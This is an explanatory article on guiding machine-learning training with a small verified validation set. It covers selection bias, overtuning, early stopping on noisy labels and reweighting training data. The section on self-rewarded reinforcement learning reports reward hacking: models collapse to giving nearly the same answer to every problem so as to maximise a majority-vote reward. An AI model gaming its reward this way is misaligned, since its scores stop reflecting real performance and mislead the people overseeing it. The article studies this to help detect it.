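# Guiding training with a small verified validation set: held-out feedback and the risk of overfitting to it

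## What held-out feedback is and what the learner sees

Held-out feedback means using a small set of examples, with answers checked by a reliable source, to guide the training of a machine-learning model without training it on those answers. The developer trains the model on other, less reliable data, scores it on the checked examples, and uses the score to decide which version of the model to keep, which settings to try, and which training data to trust. "Held-out feedback" is a descriptive name that covers most of what practitioners usually call validation, tuning or model selection.

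Checked answers are hard to produce, so developers want to use each one as much as they can. But every decision they base on a score puts a little information about the checked answers into the model. After enough of these decisions, the score can keep rising even though the model's real performance has stopped improving.

### Labels, loss and parameters

In supervised learning, a model learns from inputs paired with labels. The input might be a medical scan, a sentence or a piece of code, and the label is the answer the model should give. Training adjusts numbers inside the model called parameters, often billions of them. The learner is the model being trained.

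A loss function turns the mismatch between a prediction and a label into a number. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. Training consists of many gradient steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss on some training examples would change with each parameter, and then moves every parameter a small way in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is written θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

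In ordinary training, η is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training starts rather than learned by gradient steps. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) describes hyperparameters as inputs to the training pipeline and parameters as its outputs. It also counts data preparation choices as hyperparameters, such as how a developer fills in missing values, and points out that people who casually try a few options and keep the best are tuning hyperparameters, often without realising it. This informal tuning uses up labels just as a formal search does.

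A learner with many parameters can overfit, meaning that it lowers its training loss by memorising the training examples, mistakes included, and then does badly on new ones. To detect overfitting, developers divide their data into three sets. They compute gradient steps on the training set, compare versions of the learner on the validation set during development, and use the test set for a single measurement at the end, so that it influences no decision. The EU's AI Act has similar categories. The European Commission's *Article 3* page for the Act defines training data as data for fitting "learnable parameters", validation data as data for evaluating the system and tuning its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process", and testing data as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

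### Verified labels and weak labels

Verified labels come from a source that is nearly always right, such as an expert, a proof checker or a measured outcome, while weak labels come from cheaper sources that are often wrong. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists the common sources of weak labels as heuristic rules, knowledge bases and low-quality crowdsourcing. For instance, one set of 209 keyword rules labels each of about 9,000 online banking queries with one of 77 customer intentions. Once the rules exist, labelling another million queries costs almost nothing.

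Verified labels are hard to collect at scale. In *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had 353,500 unlabelled heart ultrasound images but fewer than 1,900 labelled ones available for development. Hospitals store the images anyway, but labelling them takes an expert's time. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) give the harder case of software security, where deciding whether a complex program contains a subtle vulnerability can be extremely expensive.

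Suppose a developer wants to train a learner to flag insecure code. An automated scanner has labelled 50,000 snippets as secure or insecure. These weak labels were cheap but contain many errors. Security engineers have verified a separate 500 snippets by hand, and the developer has to decide how to use them.

### What a score on 500 items can show

Suppose the learner gets 400 of the 500 right, a score of 80%. Another 500 snippets from the same source would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For right-or-wrong items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.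 Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The formula assumes independent items. If the snippets come in batches from the same few projects, the real error is larger. On one reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found a standard error three times the figure that assumes independence.

Comparing two learners on the same items is easier than measuring either one's accuracy. Say learner A gets 400 of 500 items right and learner B gets 414, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. If each had answered a different set of 500, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points, and the gap could easily be luck. On a shared set, most items don't help distinguish the learners, because both get them right or both get them wrong. If B alone is right on 32 items and A alone on 18, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, so the gap is about two standard errors instead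 of about one, with no additional items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general for this reason.

Oliver and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, doubted that a validation set this small is enough to choose between methods. They calculated that estimating an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 validation items. That number comes from a worst-case inequality. The standard-error formula at 80% accuracy gives about 6,100, which is still twelve times what the developer has. They also tried the paired comparison, using 1,000 labelled training images of house numbers and 100 validation images, and the noise was still larger than the differences between methods.

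Huang and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion five years later. They tuned 16 methods on four medical imaging tasks with validation sets of 235 to 600 images, never larger than the labelled training set, and found that tuning was worthwhile and in many cases necessary. The two results are probably compatible. Oliver and colleagues were trying to separate competent methods that often lay within a point of each other, and five hundred items are often too few for that. Much of the benefit of tuning comes from rejecting bad settings, which can be many points worse, and five hundred items are enough to identify those.

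### The definition

Two loops make up held-out feedback. Write W for the weakly labelled data and V for the verified set. The inner loop trains a learner on W under some choices c, which may cover hyperparameters, the selection of data or the moment to stop:

θₜ = Train(W, cₜ)

The outer loop scores the result on V and picks the next choices in the light of all the scores so far:

sₜ = Score(θₜ, V), cₜ₊₁ = Decide(s₁, …, sₜ)

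A person, an algorithm or an AI agent can run the outer loop. The feedback is held out if the verified labels are never used as targets in a gradient step on the learner and affect it only through choices the outer loop makes based on scores.

One way to check is to imagine giving the final choices to a colleague who has W but has never had access to V. If the colleague could rebuild the same learner, apart from random variation, then everything V contributed passed through those choices. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran almost exactly this experiment with AI agents. One agent used a validation set to search for a good model, and a fresh agent then tried to match that model from the training data and a very short written description of the strategy.

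When the outer loop is itself an optimisation algorithm, researchers write the arrangement as a problem with two levels. *Less is More* (2026) does so for the mixing of text sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, in the training of a large model:

minimise L_V(θ*(w)) over w, where θ*(w) minimises Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on source i and wᵢ is the weight of that source. Training fits the parameters θ only to the weighted training data and chooses the weights w to minimize the validation loss L_V. The verified labels don't appear in the lower problem, but they affect its solution through w.

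### How much information gets through

The 500 secure-or-insecure labels contain at most 500 bits of information, one per label. We can calculate an upper limit on how much of that information each form of feedback passes on. Suppose the developer saves 20 copies of the learner during training (checkpoints), or makes 20 training runs, each planned using earlier scores.

| Feedback | Most it can carry about the 500 labels |
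|---|---|
| Picking one of 20 finished checkpoints | 4.3 bits |
| 20 accuracy scores that shape later training | 179 bits |
| One average loss, reported to unlimited precision | all of them |
| Gradients of the validation loss, item by item | all of them |

Picking one of 20 options takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits. An accuracy score on 500 items has 501 possible values, so it can carry just under 9 bits, and 20 such scores can carry up to about 179. The true amount is smaller because each score is likely to be close to the previous one.

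These ceilings matter because they limit how misleading a validation score can be. Bertran and colleagues state the standard result. If the final model depends on the validation set only through one of M possible messages, fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ its validation score lies within √(ln(2M/δ)/2n) of its true performance. With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 6 points for a single learner chosen without looking at V, about 8 for the best of 20 finished checkpoints, and 36 for 20 full scores that steer later runs, which is hardly a guarantee. These are worst cases, and real searches usually do far better, but they show why the form of the feedback deserves as much attention as the number of labels.

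An average loss is riskier feedback than an accuracy because it has so many digits. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) proved that a single loss value of unlimited precision can reveal every label in the set if the predictions are suitably chosen. Rounding the loss removes most of its capacity to reveal labels.

A score of 80% measures how good the learner is, but the outer loop has to guess what would improve it. A gradient of the validation loss has one entry per parameter and gives the direction in which each should move. The gradient on a single item also reveals the item's label, as Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed in *iDLG*. If the learner gives probability p to an answer, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output for that answer is p − 1 when the answer is correct and p when it is wrong. The first is always negative and the second always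 positive, so the sign identifies the label. Their method recovered every label on three image datasets, one of them with 5,749 categories, but it needs the gradient of each item separately. Averaging over 500 items hides the individual signs, but the average still contains far more numbers than there are labels, so averaging alone doesn't prove that the labels are safe.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

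Sauer and colleagues describe the usual order, in which developers first tune the hyperparameters and then use those settings to train the final model on all the data available for development. If that data includes the 500 verified items, their labels were held out during the search but not during the final training run. This is legitimate and often gives a better learner. But the developer can't quote the final learner's score on those 500 items as a held-out result, because it is now a training score. The earlier validation score belongs to a different learner, so only a separate test set can measure the final one.

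A language model can pick up a task from a few labelled examples placed in its input, and as Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) note in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, this involves no parameter updates. A definition that mentions only parameters would therefore let the developer paste verified items into the prompt and still call them held out, even though the input would contain the answers themselves and not just a score computed by the outer loop. To rule this out, the definition counts any fixed text that accompanies the model in use as part of the learner. This applies however much the labels in a prompt help; when Mallen and Belrose combined prompts with fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), the quality of the labels in the prompt made little difference. Using the 500 items to choose between two wordings of an instruction is ordinary held-out feedback,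 provided none of the items appears in either wording.

More commonly, a developer opens the list of failures, reads the snippets the learner got wrong, and writes new training examples like them. No verified item has entered the training set, but the outer loop now uses the items and their labels as well as the scores, and a close paraphrase of a validation item with its label attached is nearly the item itself. The labels are no longer held out. If nobody records what happened, this is leakage, because label information has reached the learner by a route the designers did not count. The practice is sound when the examples come from other data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, wrote labelling rules by looking for patterns in labelled examples of each class, but they took those examples (250 for one dataset, 24 for another) from the training data and kept the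 validation set for checking the finished rules.

Some recent systems give the learner more than a score but less than the validation tasks themselves. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lets one AI model improve the prompts and tools of another. After each round, the optimising model gets the validation accuracy, some error counts, and the identifiers of the validation tasks that its last edit fixed or broke, but never the content of the tasks. The labels stay held out under the definition, but a list of which tasks changed carries much more information than a single number, and Wang and colleagues warn that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy as a result.

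*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) uses validation gradients to set the weights on individual training examples. Each update to the learner still uses only training labels as targets, and the verified labels affect only how much each example counts, so they are held out in the sense of the two-level problem. But "reading scores" describes this feedback only loosely, because the developer with 50,000 snippets now has up to 50,000 adjustable weights, each responding to a gradient that depends on the verified labels. The feedback is still held-out, but it can carry much more information about the verified labels into training, so the validation score deserves less trust.

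Validation labels can strongly influence a learner that never trains on them. In an experiment in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019), researchers took 50 training images and 50 validation images from standard datasets and used the gradient of the validation loss to tune an enormous number of hyperparameters. They did this with five kinds of model, from a linear classifier to a deep network. Every model reached 100% accuracy on the validation images but significantly lower accuracy on the test images. The models had never trained on the validation labels, but the hyperparameters had been fitted to them, and with enough hyperparameters this affects the validation score in much the same way as training on the labels directly.

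### Whether to train on the verified labels instead

The 500 verified labels are worth holding out because the other 50,000 are weak. Zhu and colleagues trained language models on weak labels and found that a well pretrained model at first predicts the correct labels better than the weak ones, but later drifts towards the weak labels, including their errors. A few verified items can tell the developer when to stop. On eight text datasets, when the researchers selected models with a weakly labelled validation set, the models barely improved on the weak labels and did no better than models with random settings. With clean validation items, every method improved on the weak labels, and about 30 items per class usually gave most of the benefit. Using verified items to make a choice can therefore improve accuracy considerably, even if the choice conveys only a few bits of information.

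A large learner can also quickly memorise all 500 items and fit them perfectly, after which its score on them no longer measures how well it does on new items. The developer could train on 400 and keep the other 100 for measurement, but at 80% accuracy the standard error on 100 items is 4 points, more than double the standard error on all 500.

Zhu and colleagues object, with a lot of evidence, that labels this good could simply be used for training. They took the clean validation sets that weak-label methods had used for selection and fine-tuned directly on them, which beat all the weak-label methods in almost every case. When they reduced the clean data, direct training generally overtook one of the strongest weak-label methods at 10 to 20 examples per class. They used one fixed recipe with no validation set, and deliberately trained far past the point where the loss had settled. At least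 for pretrained language models on these tasks, the resulting overfitting to the clean items did not hurt performance on new ones, though the researchers could no longer use the clean items to measure performance.

Zhang and colleagues replied that the tasks were too easy. They confirmed the earlier result on the old datasets, where fewer than 200 clean labels let direct training catch up in four of six cases. On two new datasets, with 31 and 77 classes, direct training needed more than 1,000 clean labels to catch up. On a third new dataset, of legal clauses with over 90% in one class, it did not catch up even with all the available clean labels.

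The disagreement is smaller than the titles of the two papers suggest. A thousand labels is only 13 per class over 77 classes, which is within the range Zhu and colleagues had reported, and 32 per class over 31 classes, which is somewhat above it. The approach that stayed ahead on the legal clauses trained on weak labels first and then fine-tuned on the clean ones, the same sequence Zhu and colleagues had recommended as the baseline to beat. So the reply is good evidence that weak labels are valuable on hard tasks, but rather weaker evidence that verified labels should never be used for training.

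The best mix of weak and verified labels also depends on their cost and the size of the model. Mallen and Belrose priced a verified label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents, then looked for the best way to spend a fixed budget. Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. From $256 to $512, training on many weak labels and then some verified ones did best, and from about $1,024 only verified labels were worth buying. At those prices the 50,000 scanner labels would cost $5,000, and the developer should have paid engineers for verified labels instead. The example makes sense only if scanner labels cost almost nothing or no more engineers are available. Larger models also needed fewer verified labels. On a broad exam-style benchmark, 1,024 examples did not reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter model knew, while 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew.

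Whether the developer with 500 verified snippets should train on them or hold them out depends on the task. If secure and insecure snippets are about equally common, there are about 250 verified examples of each, and a pretrained model that already knows a fair amount about code will very likely gain more from training on them than from their use in selection. If only one snippet in twenty is insecure, there are 25 verified insecure examples. If the flaws are also specialised, the learner may gain little from training on the set, which may still be enough to expose a bad training run. Holding out is right in that case, and also when the developer has many options to compare or no other way to measure the result. If there is a separate test set, the developer can do both, using the 500 snippets to choose the settings and the stopping point and then training on them.

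Verified labels count toward the total number of labels used, however they are used. Perez and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for language models. Instructions that researchers had picked by accuracy on held-out examples were 5 to 7 points more accurate than instructions picked using only five training examples. Earlier work had reported the higher figures as learning from a handful of examples. Their rule is to compare methods that use the same total number of training and validation labels. A developer who says that the insecure-code learner needed no verified training labels has still used 500 verified labels, so the fair comparison is with a learner that trained on all 500.

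## Choosing among trained models by validation score

The simplest way to use held-out feedback is to choose among trained models. The developer scores several versions of the learner on the 500 verified snippets and keeps the one that scores highest. The versions can be snapshots from one training run or come from many runs with different settings.

### Early stopping and checkpoint choice

During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, such as after every epoch (one pass through the training data). *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using them. In post-hoc selection, training runs to its planned end and the developer keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. In patience-based early stopping, the developer scores each checkpoint as it is saved and ends the run after a fixed number of epochs, called the patience,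 without a new best score. With a patience of three, a run whose verified accuracy is 74, 78, 80, 79, 79 and 78 percent over successive epochs stops after the sixth, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from the third.

Early stopping saves computing time but can miss a later improvement, so the choice of validation score matters more. Apicella and colleagues trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image datasets, and chose checkpoints either by a validation loss or by the metric they cared about, such as accuracy. Neither was best in every case. When every checkpoint was available, choosing by the metric often did as well as choosing by a loss, or better. When the same score also decided when to stop, choosing by the metric could do worse. This is probably because accuracy on a small set changes in coarse steps, such as 0.2 percentage points on 500 items,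 so it can stay flat for long enough to trigger early stopping while the model is still improving.

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much choosing a checkpoint improves fine-tuned language models. They took 60 completed training runs on mathematics problems and chose a checkpoint from each with about 300 validation examples. Choosing by the accuracy of the model's generated answers beat choosing by validation loss by 0.7 percentage points on separate test questions. Using about 300 examples instead of 32 added 0.3 points. But compared with keeping the last checkpoint, choosing by accuracy gained 0.01 points, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.35, and choosing by loss lost 0.7 points. New runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 validation questions, showed the same pattern. The best and worst checkpoints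 in a run typically differed by 3.5 points, but choosing with the validation sets did not clearly improve on keeping the last one. Choosing a checkpoint can help much more when performance peaks and then falls, as it often does on weak labels.

Some researchers prefer not to use the validation set to decide when to stop training. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) stopped training according to how tightly the training examples of each class clustered inside the network, which needs no validation labels. The baseline already used validation scores to pick its hyperparameters, and the researchers thought that using the same scores to pick their own checkpoint would bias the comparison in their favour.

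### Searching over hyperparameters

With a single training run, the developer can choose only among its checkpoints. More runs provide more candidates, and they can differ in learning rate, network size, or how confident the scanner must be before its label enters the training set. Grid search tries every combination of a few preset values, so five values for each of three hyperparameters means 125 runs. Random search draws each combination at random from preset ranges. For the same number of runs, it tests more distinct values of each hyperparameter than grid search does, which helps when only one or two of them matter much. With either method, the developer can plan all the runs before seeing any scores.

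Bayesian optimisation is an adaptive search. After a few initial training runs, the algorithm fits a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the validation score of untried settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then tries settings where the predicted score is high, or uncertain enough that the actual score could be high. It adds the results to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats. The verified labels therefore influence which models are trained as well as which one is selected.

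### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose the search produces 100 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Their scores on the 500 snippets will still differ, with the standard error of 1.8 points worked out earlier. The developer keeps the candidate with the highest score. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 84.5%. It will still get only 80% of new snippets right, so the extra 4.5 points are selection bias.

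This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is 2.8 points for the best of 10, 3.3 for the best of 20 and 5.8 for the best of 1,000. On average it is at most σ√(2 ln k), where σ is the standard error and k is the number of candidates. Adding validation items reduces the bias as it reduces the standard error, so with 2,000 verified snippets the best of 100 would score only about 2.2 points too high.

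Selection bias can be large when there are very few validation items. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), researchers repairing a compressed robot-control model chose the checkpoint that had succeeded in 24 of 36 selection trials. In 36 new trials it succeeded 18 times, while the checkpoints just before and after it succeeded 20 and 21 times. The paper reports the 18 because switching to a neighbouring checkpoint would have meant selecting on the test trials. Selection bias probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the selection trials reused scenes from the training recordings.

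Real candidates are seldom independent. The developer trained all 100 candidates on the same scanner labels, so they will mostly get the same snippets wrong. The error in each score is the sum of a part that all the candidates share, which depends on which 500 snippets happen to be in the set, and a part specific to that candidate. The shared part raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages to zero over possible validation sets, so only the individual part produces selection bias. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the individual part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), and the bias for 100 candidates falls from 2.5σ to 2.5σ√(1 − ρ).

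In the earlier comparison, learners A and B differed on 50 of the 500 snippets. If every pair among the 100 candidates differed that often, the correlation would be about 0.69 and the bias about 2.5 points instead of 4.5. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run should differ on even fewer items, so choosing among them usually adds less bias than choosing among separate runs.

Candidates are also rarely equally good, which is why selection is useful. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ, and each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the winner's score will be about 2.5√(τ² + σ²) above the average candidate's, and a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead will be real. If τ is 3 points, the winner looks 8.8 points better than average and is really 6.5 points better. If τ is half a point, it looks 4.7 points better and is really 0.3 points better. Both gains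 look substantial, and the developer can't tell from the winning score alone how much of the gain is real.

### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

The argument that model selection can itself overfit is usually traced to a 2010 paper by Cawley and Talbot, summarised in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025). Any selection criterion computed from a finite sample has some variance, so a search that optimises it hard enough can pick models that do well on that sample and badly elsewhere. Cawley and Talbot showed validation performance improving while test performance got worse on synthetic data, but their evidence from real data was more limited. Ng had noted in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error, and proposed choosing one a little further down the ranking. This worked on noisy synthetic data but could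 be too cautious when there was less noise.

Schneider and colleagues define two quantities that are easy to confuse. Here, val(λ) is the validation error of the settings λ, test(λ) is their true error on new data, and λ*ₜ is the incumbent, the settings with the lowest validation error after t trials.

Meta-overfitting at trial t = test(λ*ₜ) − val(λ*ₜ)

Overtuning at trial t = test(λ*ₜ) − the lowest test(λ*ₛ) among all incumbents up to t

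Meta-overfitting is the amount by which the selected model's validation score exceeds its true accuracy. Overtuning is the true accuracy the developer lost by replacing an earlier model that was better. The 100 equally good candidates produce 4.5 points of meta-overfitting but no overtuning, because replacing one with another doesn't lower true accuracy.

A biased validation score can still rank candidates correctly, even when the bias differs between them. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one choice of settings has a validation error of 30% and a true error of 40%, and a later one has 20% and 35%. The validation errors are too low by 10 and 15 points, but choosing the lower one still selects the better settings. Overtuning requires a gap between validation and true error, since otherwise both would rank the candidates identically, but a gap that is the same for every candidate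 doesn't change their order.

To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the starting settings. If a search starts at a true error of 25%, reaches 20% and finishes at 21%, its relative overtuning is 0.2, because it lost a fifth of its gain. They call overtuning severe when this value is above 1, which means that the search finished worse than it started.

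They then reanalysed published records from seven large tuning studies. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, 70% (including those) lost less than a tenth of their gain, and about 10% had severe overtuning. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs that never improved true performance by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by such a small gain gives meaningless numbers. So roughly 6% of all runs found a real improvement and then ended up below their starting point. Some of the excluded runs may also have finished below theirs. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs overtuned and more than 15% did so severely.

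One of the seven studies had varied the conditions systematically, with 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each on ten two-class datasets. Schneider and colleagues used it to estimate what makes overtuning more likely:

- **Dataset size.** Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds.
- **Resampling.** The riskiest method was a single split with 20% of the data held out for validation. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, trains five times with a different part held out each time, and averages the scores. Repeating this five times with new divisions cut the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split.
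- **Metric.** Scoring by ROC AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, doubled the odds compared with accuracy. But when overtuning did occur, the relative loss was largest with accuracy and less than half as large with log loss.
- **Learner.** CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, had about five times the odds of a simple linear model.

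Longer searches also raised the odds of overtuning, though the effect levelled off. In a separate comparison limited to 250 trials and scored by ROC AUC, Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when it did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that its surrogate model may smooth out some of the noise in individual scores.

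The developer's 500 verified snippets are roughly equivalent to holding out 20% of 2,500 examples, which is in the middle of the range the study covered. Cross-validation adds little here because it helps by using every labelled example for validation, and held-out feedback already uses every verified example that way.

Tuning is still worth doing despite these risks. Schneider and colleagues compare a developer who tries one configuration, with a true error of 35%, and another who tries ten and ends with a true error of 22% after earlier selecting one with 20%. Only the second developer has overtuned, by 2 percentage points, but their model is still much better.

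### Stopping before the learner copies the weak labels

As Zhu and colleagues found with language models, a learner trained on weak labels can start out well and then begin to reproduce the labels' errors. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, studied this in small networks trained on images of handwritten digits, some with deliberately wrong labels. They tried to decide when to stop training from the predictions alone, stopping when the predictions' "statistical complexity" peaked. This measure is low when predictions are evenly spread over the classes or completely certain, and higher in between. With up to 40% of the labels corrupted at random, the rule did about as well as established stopping rules, but it did substantially worse at 60% and above, where stopping early matters most.

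In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a stronger model, the student, on those weak labels. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is the student's improvement over the small model as a share of the improvement the stronger model would have shown if trained on true labels. If the small model is 70% accurate and the stronger model reaches 90% with true labels, a student at 80% has recovered half the gap.

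When the student was much stronger than the small model, its accuracy often rose and then started to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning the small model's systematic errors rather than memorising individual examples, since it had not yet seen any example twice. Shi, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, also report significant overfitting, which they attribute to the strong model's ability to fit wrong labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, warns against training the strong model for too long.

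Burns and colleagues measured how much it would help to stop each run at its true peak. On language classification tasks, using the true labels to decide when to stop recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the weak labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. These figures are percentages of the gap, so if the gap is 20 points of accuracy, recovering another 15% of it adds 3 points.

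Burns and colleagues called stopping by true labels "cheating" and did not count it as a valid method. Their experiments model a future in which AI systems do tasks that people cannot evaluate, so there would be no true labels to stop by. They had also stopped on the test labels, and they note that the best scores may be slightly too high because the evaluations were noisy, which is selection bias again. The developer with 500 verified snippets does have true labels and can ordinarily stop by them. The objection still holds for tasks where nobody can verify even a few hundred answers. For those, Burns and colleagues had some success with an extra loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradict the weak labels. When the models differed greatly, this term cut the advantage of stopping by true labels over stopping by weak ones from 15 points to about 5.

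Sometimes the developer can trust the labels for only one class. The classifier in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) separates genuine astronomical events from false detections, but some of the detections that the survey labels false are genuine. The researchers therefore inserted artificial events, whose labels they could trust, and kept the checkpoint that missed the fewest of them. This score ignores false detections classified as genuine, so a model that classified every detection as genuine would score perfectly. The method relies on the ordinary training loss to prevent that.

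### Stopping reinforcement learning on self-generated rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. When nobody has verified the correct answers, developers can compute the reward from the model's own output. The most common method is majority voting, which rewards an answer if it matches the model's most frequent answer to that problem.

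He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does to a single problem. If the majority answer has probability p, the best response to the reward is to raise it to

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, a majority answer at 40% goes to 64% and then to 83%. A real training step moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority answer is correct. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model only became surer of its original answer, right or wrong.

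Majority voting works at first because the most frequent answer is often correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,398 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy on separate test problems initially rose about as fast as it did with true rewards. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the self-generated reward jumped. The model had learned to maximise agreement by giving nearly the same final answer to every problem.

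A small verified set was enough to show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the problems, about 174, with their true answers, and stopped at the step where accuracy on them was highest. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that step. The standard error on 174 problems can be nearly 4 points, but accuracy drops by much more than that when a model collapses to one repeated answer.

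The developer can't choose a safe number of steps in advance, because the peak comes at very different times. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that base models trained on internal feedback generally improved for only about 20 steps before declining, although a model already specialised in mathematics kept improving. He et al. tested five kinds of self-generated reward and tuned the settings of each. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

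Whether training collapses also depends on the number of training problems. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistent reward hacking (the reward rises but the answers don't improve) with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a shared direction of change through which training on one problem affects the others. Removing that direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse again.

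Choosing checkpoints by validation score can also hide instability from readers. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, selects the checkpoint with the highest validation success for every method and uses benchmark scores only for reporting. This is good practice, but the reported score can come from a method's peak even if the method later deteriorates. The paper therefore examines the full training curves separately.

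Early stopping can only keep the best model a run has already produced. On the competition problems, Shafayat and colleagues' self-rewarded run peaked at about 75% of the final performance of training with true rewards, which kept improving after the self-rewarded run had collapsed. They could also prevent the collapse by taking the majority answers from the original model and never updating them. Training was then much more stable and reached about the same accuracy, so part of the problem was that the model kept changing its own reward.

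## Setting weights on training data by validation loss

Besides choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters, a developer can use the verified set to weight each weakly labelled example, which changes how much it counts in training. An example with weight 0 is left out of training, and one with weight 2 counts double. If the scanner has mislabelled a fifth of the 50,000 snippets, good weights would remove most of the mislabelled snippets and keep the others. Nobody knows which snippets are mislabelled, so the developer looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on the 500 verified snippets.

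### The two-level problem

Ren and colleagues treat this as the two-level (bilevel) optimisation problem from the first section, but give each training example its own weight wᵢ instead of giving one to each text source. The outer problem is still to minimise L_V, the average loss on the verified set. The weights can't be negative, because training would then increase the loss on some examples without limit, which usually makes training unstable.

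Trial and error is hopeless here. Testing one set of weights takes a full training run, and changing each of 50,000 weights once would take 50,000 runs. The developer needs the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* gives a general formula for a learner that has finished training, and for example weights it becomes

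∂L_V/∂wᵢ = −g_V · H⁻¹gᵢ

Here g_V is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the learner's parameters, gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on example i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. Giving example i slightly more weight would move the trained parameters in the direction −H⁻¹gᵢ. The dot product of g_V with that move gives its effect on the validation loss.

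For a learner with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so nobody inverts it directly. The paper approximates H⁻¹ with the first few terms of the series I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …. Each extra term amounts to looking one more training step ahead. Keeping only the first term replaces H⁻¹ with I, which reduces the formula to a dot product between two gradients.

This shortcut loses some accuracy. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, researchers tuned a network that altered the training images. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.1% with the first term alone and 94.6% with three terms, so the first term gave about three quarters of the gain.

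### The one-step rule

Ren and colleagues arrive at the same dot product by looking a single gradient step ahead. The learner draws a small batch of training examples, and the algorithm computes a trial step in which example i has weight εᵢ:

θ′(ε) = θ − η Σᵢ εᵢgᵢ

By the chain rule, the validation loss after this step changes with εᵢ, starting from zero, at the rate

∂L_V(θ′)/∂εᵢ = −η g_V · gᵢ

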